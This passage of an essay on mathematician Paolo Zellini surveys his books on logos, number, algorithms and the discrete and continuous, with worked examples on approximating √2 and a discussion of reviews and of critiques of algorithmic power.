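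Ritual, geometry and calculation thus share a single operation, enlarging a figure while keeping its form. The mathematics of the gnomon can't show whether one of them grew out of another, because it is the same whoever used it first. The American mathematician and historian Abraham Seidenberg argued in the 1960s that geometry originated in ritual, and Zellini is sympathetic to the idea. But the oldest written numbers, from Mesopotamia, mostly record goods such as grain and livestock, and the surviving Indian altar manuals are much later.

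### *Numero e logos*

*Numero e logos* (2010) grew out of a lecture that Zellini gave at the University of Parma on 27 April 2006. Part of the lecture went into *Il logos della scienza* (2007), which has 74 pages, according to Libreria Coletti's *Logos della scienza (Il)*. The 2010 book has 449 pages, with 32 pages of bibliography, according to the French national library's record, *Numero e logos*.

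The Greek word *logos* usually means "word", "speech" or "reason". Zellini argues that it once also meant "number". According to the bookseller's summary in Herder's *Número y «logos»*, he finds both senses together in Homer, in the early poems on the birth of the gods, in tragedy and in the Pythagoreans. The summary also compares the meaning of number in sources on the ritual origin of mathematics with the meaning *logos* later took on in Christianity.

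Zellini begins with a scene from the *Odyssey*. The gods have kept Menelaus on the island of Pharos for twenty days without wind. To find out how to leave, he has to catch the sea god Proteus, who comes ashore at noon, counts his seals in fives and sleeps among them. Menelaus and three companions hide under sealskins. Proteus counts them along with the seals and lies down, and the men seize him. He turns into a lion, a snake, water and a tree, then gives up and tells them the truth.

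Homer's verb for what Proteus does is *legein*, the source of *logos*. Zellini collects other places in Homer where it means picking out and counting. Odysseus draws four companions by lot to help him blind the Cyclops and counts himself as the fifth. Agamemnon imagines numbering the Greek and Trojan armies, and Achilles picks twelve young Trojans out of the river as captives. The catalogue of ships in the *Iliad* is also a count of this kind, and Homer calls on the Muses before he begins it. In this early sense, to tell was to go through things one by one, and the English "teller" can still mean a person who counts votes or money.

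This part of the argument is strong because it depends on passages that anyone can look up, but Zellini's next step is bolder. Proteus includes in his count something that doesn't belong there, and this mistake leads to his telling the truth. Zellini sees in it a first mythical picture of the irrational number, which no ratio of whole numbers can express and which science represents only indirectly, through formal definitions or approximation. Homer never refers to irrational numbers, which Greek mathematicians discovered only later. Zellini himself asks whether one may attribute an allegorical intention to Homer, since deliberate allegory seems to begin only in the sixth century BC. He answers that Homer's words already contain themes to which later writers kept returning. The comparison is therefore an interpretation of the myth and provides no evidence about the history of mathematics.

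Zellini is careful elsewhere, offering no theory of why Proteus counts in fives beyond the obvious explanation, the fingers of one hand. He also notes that Homer uses the form *lekto* for "counted" and, two lines later, for "lay down", and that the two verbs come from different roots. He still asks whether the meanings are connected, and turns to the philosopher Martin Heidegger for help, where many philologists would call it a coincidence.

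The second part of the book deals with the Bible, the Jewish philosopher Philo of Alexandria, and Christianity, and the third returns to mathematics. Its longest chapter, 48 pages in the Spanish edition, is about the diagonal method, Cantor's way of proving that some infinities are larger than others. Take endless rows of zeros and ones, and suppose someone claims to have listed them all, as a first row, a second row and so on:

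**0** 1 0 1 …  
1 **1** 1 1 …  
0 0 **0** 0 …  
1 0 0 **1** …

Changing every digit on the diagonal, which begins 0, 1, 0, 1, gives a new row that begins 1, 0, 1, 0. It differs from the first row in the first place, from the second row in the second place, and so on, so it isn't in the list. The same thing happens with any list, so there are more such rows than whole numbers to label them. In 1936 Alan Turing adapted the argument to prove that no algorithm can answer certain questions about what a computing machine will do.

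The next chapter is titled "Numerical calculation and the power of science", so the subject of Zellini's later books on algorithms had already appeared in 2010, at the end of a long history of the word *logos*.

### Calvino's praise, real and doubtful

Calvino did more than any other reader to make Zellini known outside mathematics. Harvard had invited Calvino to give the Norton Lectures in 1985–86, and he had written five of the six when he died in September 1985. His widow, Esther Calvino, published them. In the third, "Esattezza" ("Exactitude"), Calvino says he has read, reread and pondered *Breve storia dell'infinito* more than any other Italian book of recent years.

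Calvino had meant to talk about precision in literature and found himself talking about infinity. He says that when he tries to concentrate on one story, everything it leaves out begins to interest him more. To protect himself, he keeps dividing the subject into smaller parts, until he loses himself in the infinitely small as he had before in the infinitely vast. He found this difficulty in Zellini's book, with a history going back to the Greeks, which helps to explain his praise. That praise is good evidence of what the book meant to a novelist, but Calvino does not try to judge it as history or mathematics.

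The American sales page for Zellini's *The Mathematics of the Gods and the Algorithms of Men* quotes Calvino as calling the infinity book "one of the finest books ever published" and as ranking it with the most important "of the twentieth or twenty-first centuries". An audiobook seller's author page, *Paolo Zellini*, has a shorter version. Neither page cites an essay, letter or interview, and the origin of the praise remains unknown. In his lecture "Esattezza", Calvino compares the book only with recent Italian books. He died in 1985, so he is unlikely to have ranked it among books of the twenty-first century. Until someone produces a source, one can safely attribute only the judgement in the lecture to him.

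The doubtful version has still influenced how people read Zellini. Tony Mann, who reviewed Zellini's 2016 book for *Times Higher Education* in May 2020, repeated the words about the finest books ever published and wrote that they had given him high expectations. He found it full of interesting ideas but felt it offered "a rather limited view of mathematics".

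## Books on algorithms and their power, 2016 to the present

Zellini returned to calculation in *La matematica degli dèi e gli algoritmi degli uomini*, which Adelphi published in October 2016 and which came out in English in 2020 as *The Mathematics of the Gods and the Algorithms of Men*. He asks what kind of reality numbers have. In the synopsis on Il Libraio's page, the question is whether the mind invents numbers or uses them to discover something that exists in the world.

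Reviewing the book in the Church Times in 2021, the Cambridge theologian Andrew Davison explained that the two halves of its title correspond to these two possibilities. He took the mathematics of the gods to be eternal realities that people can only discover, and the algorithms of men to be what people can construct in finitely many steps, perhaps from an arbitrary starting point. Zellini leans towards the second view and holds that the numbers with the best claim to reality are those that one can calculate.

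### The square root of two

The diagonal of a square with side 1 has length √2, and no fraction equals it. If a fraction d/s in lowest terms equaled √2, then d² = 2s², so d would be even. Writing d = 2k gives s² = 2k², so s would be even too, and d/s would not be in lowest terms.

Greek mathematicians had a way of finding fractions that come close. Start with a side s = 1 and a diagonal d = 1. The next side is s + d and the next diagonal is 2s + d:

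| Side | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 29 | 70 | 169 | 408 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 1 | 3 | 7 | 17 | 41 | 99 | 239 | 577 |

The fractions d/s are 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12 and so on. They work because d² − 2s² is always 1 or −1. In the first column it is 1 − 2 = −1, and each step only reverses the sign:

(2s + d)² − 2(s + d)² = −(d² − 2s²)

The square of d/s therefore differs from 2 by exactly 1/s². For example, (17/12)² = 289/144 = 2 + 1/144. As s grows, the fractions approach √2 and are alternately below and above it.

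Newton's method, the same iteration that the gnomon leads to, gets there faster. For √2, each step replaces x by the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 3/2, this gives

(3/2 + 4/3)/2 = 17/12  
(17/12 + 24/17)/2 = 577/408

These are the fourth and eighth fractions in the table. The next step gives the sixteenth, 665857/470832, which is correct to eleven decimal places.

The value 577/408 also occurs in the Shulba Sutras, the Vedic altar manuals. A builder who wants to double the area of a square altar needs its diagonal as the new side. The rule is to increase the old side by a third of itself, add a quarter of that third, and take away a thirty-fourth of that quarter:

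1 + 1/3 + 1/(3 × 4) − 1/(3 × 4 × 34) = 577/408

For a side of 10 metres, the result is wrong by about a fiftieth of a millimetre. The first three terms add up to 17/12, and the last is exactly the correction that Newton's method makes at that point. The manuals state the rule without deriving it, and one can reach the same fraction in other ways, as the table shows, so the match does not prove that the priests knew the method.

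Zellini also compares the altars with differential calculus, a connection Tony Mann calls insightful in his review. The gnomon that enlarges a square of side x to one of side x + h has area 2xh + h². For small h this is about 2x times h, and 2x is the derivative of x².

### Computable in principle and in practice

A number is computable in principle if some algorithm can produce as many of its digits as required. √2 is computable, but most real numbers are not. Every algorithm is a finite text, so one could list all possible algorithms, but Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no list can include every real number.

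Zellini asks for more than this. A reader on Il Libraio's page picks out, as representative of the book, a sentence from the English edition saying that "algorithmic constructability and efficiency are both requisite" for deciding which numbers exist. An algorithm can be correct and still too slow to use. To find √2 to thirty decimal places, one could start at 1 and raise the last place by one unit at a time until the square passes 2. This is certain to finish, but it needs about 4 × 10²⁹ trials, which at a hundred million a second would take nearly ten thousand times the age of the universe. Newton's method, starting from 3/2, reaches the same precision in five steps.

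An efficient calculation can still fail because of rounding error. The powers of r = √2 − 1 shrink towards zero, and since r² = 1 − 2r, each power equals the one two places back minus twice the previous one. If a machine stores r as 0.4142, it starts from 1 and 0.4142 and gets 0.1716, 0.0710, 0.0296, 0.0118, 0.0060 and then −0.0002, although every power of a positive number is positive. The arithmetic after the start is exact, so the error comes entirely from the missing digits of r, and each step multiplies that error by about 2.4. Multiplying by 0.4142 every time would have avoided this problem.

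Zellini's standard is hard to fault as a guide to useful computation. It is less convincing as a test of what exists, because efficiency depends on what people know and which machines they have. Under this test, a number could become real when someone finds a faster algorithm for it. Zellini can partly avoid this problem by treating reality as a matter of degree, and the historian Michael Barany, in a review, reads him as saying that some numbers are more real than others.

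Mann objects that not all calculations involve rounding errors, and that Zellini concentrates on the kind of computing that comes from applied mathematical models. His example of what this leaves out is the Monster, a finite collection of about 8 × 10⁵³ symmetries that specialists regard as real. They can represent each symmetry as a table of zeros and ones with 196,882 rows and as many columns. A computer multiplies these tables exactly, without rounding, using the rule 1 + 1 = 0. A single table takes up about 5 gigabytes, and nobody could ever list them all, but two well-chosen tables generate all the others by multiplication. Mathematicians thus have a complete description of an object far too large to write out, and it isn't clear how real it would be by a test based on efficiency.

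### Reviews of the English edition

Mann liked the book more than its other reviewers. He called it stimulating and said it left him with more questions than answers, which he meant as praise. Davison thought the tension between discovery and construction a promising subject, but found no overall project and no conclusion, and wrote that the book "simply stops dead". He knows a good deal of mathematics and still found it hard going. According to Publishers Weekly, the book shows how mathematical ideas met philosophical ones, as when the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer described thinking as a sequence in time, much like an iterative calculation. It does not show how mathematics changed the wider culture, although its subtitle, "A Cultural History", promises this.

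The most searching review is Barany's *Let's leave philosophers to puzzle over the reality of numbers* (2020), which also ran in The Spectator Australia as *Mathematical mysteries* (2020). Barany admired one idea, Zellini's argument that in the philosophically important cases, from antiquity onwards, counting gave reality to the things counted. This reverses the usual assumption that things come before numbers, so that there have to be two apples before there is a number two.

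Barany objects to Zellini's evidence, which leaves out most of the counting that people have actually done and relies on philosophical texts about divine and natural existence, where numbers do appear as a source of reality. In Barany's judgement, Zellini also ignores decades of recent scholarship, and many of his historical claims are incorrect when taken at face value. This is a serious criticism of a cultural history, but it weakens the argument about computation less, because that argument doesn't depend on what Vedic priests or Greek philosophers believed.

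Barany also criticises Zellini for treating the sources he knows as representative of everything he wants to explain, and compares this to how data-driven organisations use algorithms. They record a tiny fraction of people's experience, run algorithms on it, and act on the results, creating new realities that override the experience itself. Barany therefore considers Zellini's idea that numbers make things real timely, and the book ends with a reference to populations, economics and nuclear fission. He still advises most readers to look elsewhere for the history of the power of numbers.

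### *La dittatura del calcolo*

Zellini's next book, *La dittatura del calcolo* ("The Dictatorship of Calculation"), has a more political title. Adelphi published it in 2018, according to Mezza's essay on the politics of computing power, *La potenza di calcolo come scontro fra calcolanti e calcolati* (2023). Mezza quotes one sentence from the book: "the virtually despotic character of algorithms lies in their prescriptive structure".

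"Prescriptive" is the easier part of the claim to interpret. One can accept a theorem and do nothing, whereas an algorithm leaves nothing to the judgement of the person or machine carrying it out. "Virtually" is more ambiguous, because the Italian *virtualmente* can mean "practically", as in English, or "potentially". If Zellini meant "potentially", algorithms are not despotic as they stand, and something else has to make them so.

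That reading fits the facts better, because long division is as prescriptive as any algorithm and does not oppress anyone. To conclude that an algorithm is despotic, one needs at least two more premises: that an organisation lets the result settle a decision about people, and that those people have no practical way to contest it. The sentence Mezza quotes contains neither premise. It also doesn't specify who holds the power or what anyone should do about it, so Mezza's answers to those questions are not evidence of what Zellini thinks.

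A simple example helps to separate the calculation from its use. Suppose a city allots flats by points. A family gets two points for each year on the waiting list and five for each child, and loses one for every thousand euros of yearly income. Families with at least 20 points get a flat. A family that has waited six years, has three children and earns 8,000 euros has 12 + 15 − 8 = 19 points, so the city turns it down. But the income figure is from last year, and one parent has since lost a job. With the current figure of 5,000 euros, the family would have 22 points.

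The arithmetic is right both times. Officials chose the weights, the threshold and last year's income, and told the clerk to follow the score. If the clerk could correct the income or overrule the result, the same calculation would be advice. So most of the fault here lies with the institution.

Some of it does belong to the method, because somebody has to write the rule before the cases arrive, and the rule can take account only of what the form records as a number. A bad rule harms everyone it covers, not just the people who come to one prejudiced clerk's desk, and each decision takes almost no work. The problem is worse when nobody wrote the rule, as in neural networks like the ones Zellini's group trained. Their weights come from minimising an error, and an official may be unable to say why one applicant scored 19 and another 22. Calculation makes this authority easy to exercise and hard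 to question, though it doesn't create it.

Mezza goes further and argues that calculation is authoritarian by nature, whoever owns it. He cites the media theorist Alexander Galloway for the idea that algorithms turn meaning into behaviour and can run without anyone being aware of it. Society then divides into the "calculators" and the "calculated". Public ownership alone would not end the division, because a democratic state that calculates its citizens still has an advantage over them.

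His remedies suggest a less sweeping diagnosis. He wants cities, universities and professions such as medicine and journalism to bargain with the technology companies. Universities, for instance, could check algorithms and help to reprogram them, provided that they stop taking money from the firms they are supposed to check. He argues that laws alone are not enough, and compares them with Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970, which would have had no effect without the factory councils that enforced it. Bargaining would change who decides an algorithm's instructions and who can challenge them, but a reprogrammed algorithm would be just as prescriptive as the old one. If bargaining can still make algorithms less oppressive, their prescriptive structure can't be the whole problem.

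In *3000 Years of Algorithmic Rituals*, Pasquinelli (2019) uses Zellini's work to reach a similar conclusion about artificial intelligence. He argues that even the most complex algorithms grow out of material practices and an earlier division of space, time and labour, as today's machine learning grows out of personal data and collective behaviour. His ancient example is the Agnicayana, the Vedic ritual of building the fire altar. In a passage of the essay that appears in KIM HfG Karlsruhe's *A new text by Prof. Matteo Pasquinelli for e-flux journal #101*, he credits Zellini with discovering that the ritual served to pass on techniques of approximation comparable to the calculus of Leibniz and Newton. The comparison is generous, because the calculus is a general method and the altar manuals contain rules for particular figures. His argument about power doesn't depend on it, though. If algorithms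 take their form from the way a society already organises people and work, an explanation of their authority has to include that organisation.

### *Discreto e continuo* and *Il teorema di Pitagora*

In *Discreto e continuo* ("Discrete and Continuous", 2022), Zellini turned from the power of calculation to what people can know through it. Its thirty chapters trace the history of what he calls an error. Donghi (2022) explains the error as the long-standing belief that the continuous comes first, although "what we actually know is only the discrete". In Zellini's view, mathematicians define and construct the continuous by calculating with discrete things, rather than starting with a whole and cutting it into parts.

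In the table of fractions for √2, those in the odd places (1, 7/5, 41/29 and 239/169) are all too small, and those in the even places (3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408) are all too large. The gap between the last two is 1/68,952, and it shrinks towards zero as the table continues. In the nineteenth century the German mathematician Richard Dedekind turned this squeezing into a definition. He divided all fractions into those below √2 and those above it, and let the division itself stand for the missing number. Donghi credits Dedekind, Cantor and their predecessor Bernard Bolzano with a notion of continuity that, unlike Aristotle's, does not depend on time.

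Zellini traces the older idea's strong influence well beyond mathematics. He begins with a scene in Rabelais in which devils with bodies of air fill all the space that human beings leave empty. For the ancient philosopher Iamblichus, demons and heroes formed an unbroken scale between God and the soul. Vedic priests used geometry in their ritual to restore a unity that the sacrifice of creation had broken. Zellini also follows the French philosopher Simone Weil, who placed quantum theory in a long tradition because science since the Greeks had been a kind of dialogue between the continuous and the discontinuous.

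Calling all this an error is partly too strong, because Zellini himself accepts, as Donghi reports, that thought can't do without the continuous, however obscure it is. Numerical analysts need it too, because they judge a discrete answer by how close it comes to the continuous solution. Dedekind's construction has a further difficulty, because it uses all the fractions at once, an actual infinity, while a calculation produces only finitely many. Calculation can place √2 between 239/169 and 577/408, or in some narrower gap, but reaching the number itself takes an assumption that no calculation can supply.

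Donghi finds the deeper motive for the book in chapter 23, on the 1900 mathematicians' congress in Paris, where David Hilbert presented his famous open problems. Hilbert liked an older French mathematician's saying that a theory isn't perfect until you can explain it to the first person you meet in the street. Zellini replies that a simple explanation can't replace a long apprenticeship. He proposes that science communicators recover the original motives for a theory and then follow how it changed, including its social setting and even the myths behind it. Donghi supports this and wants more history of science in schools, but admits that readers without specialist training will struggle with Zellini's own attempt.

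*Il teorema di Pitagora* ("Pythagoras's Theorem"), a 157-page book published in September 2023, applies this approach to a single result. According to Libreria Coletti's description, the theorem is very old and belongs to several cultures, and advanced mathematics still depends on it. Modern calculation, however, has carefully removed the religious and philosophical motives that marked its origin. It thereby loses a wider kind of exactness, and with it the ideal world that the mathematician Hermann Weyl considered its heart.

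Zellini's own research illustrates both the survival and the removal. When his group replaced a matrix A with the nearest circulant, they were dropping a perpendicular in a space with one dimension for each entry, so Pythagoras's theorem applies. For the 3 by 3 matrix whose nearest circulant has first row (3, 2/3, 2/3), the squares of A's entries add up to 33, which equals the sum for the circulant, 29⅔, plus the sum for the difference between the two matrices, 3⅓. The theorem works for tables of numbers as well as for altars because it does not depend on what a right angle meant to the Pythagoreans. The loss that the publisher describes is therefore a loss of meaning for the people who use the theorem and does not affect its accuracy.

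*Il teorema di Pitagora* seems to be Zellini's latest book, and he has made no known public statement on artificial intelligence since 2023.
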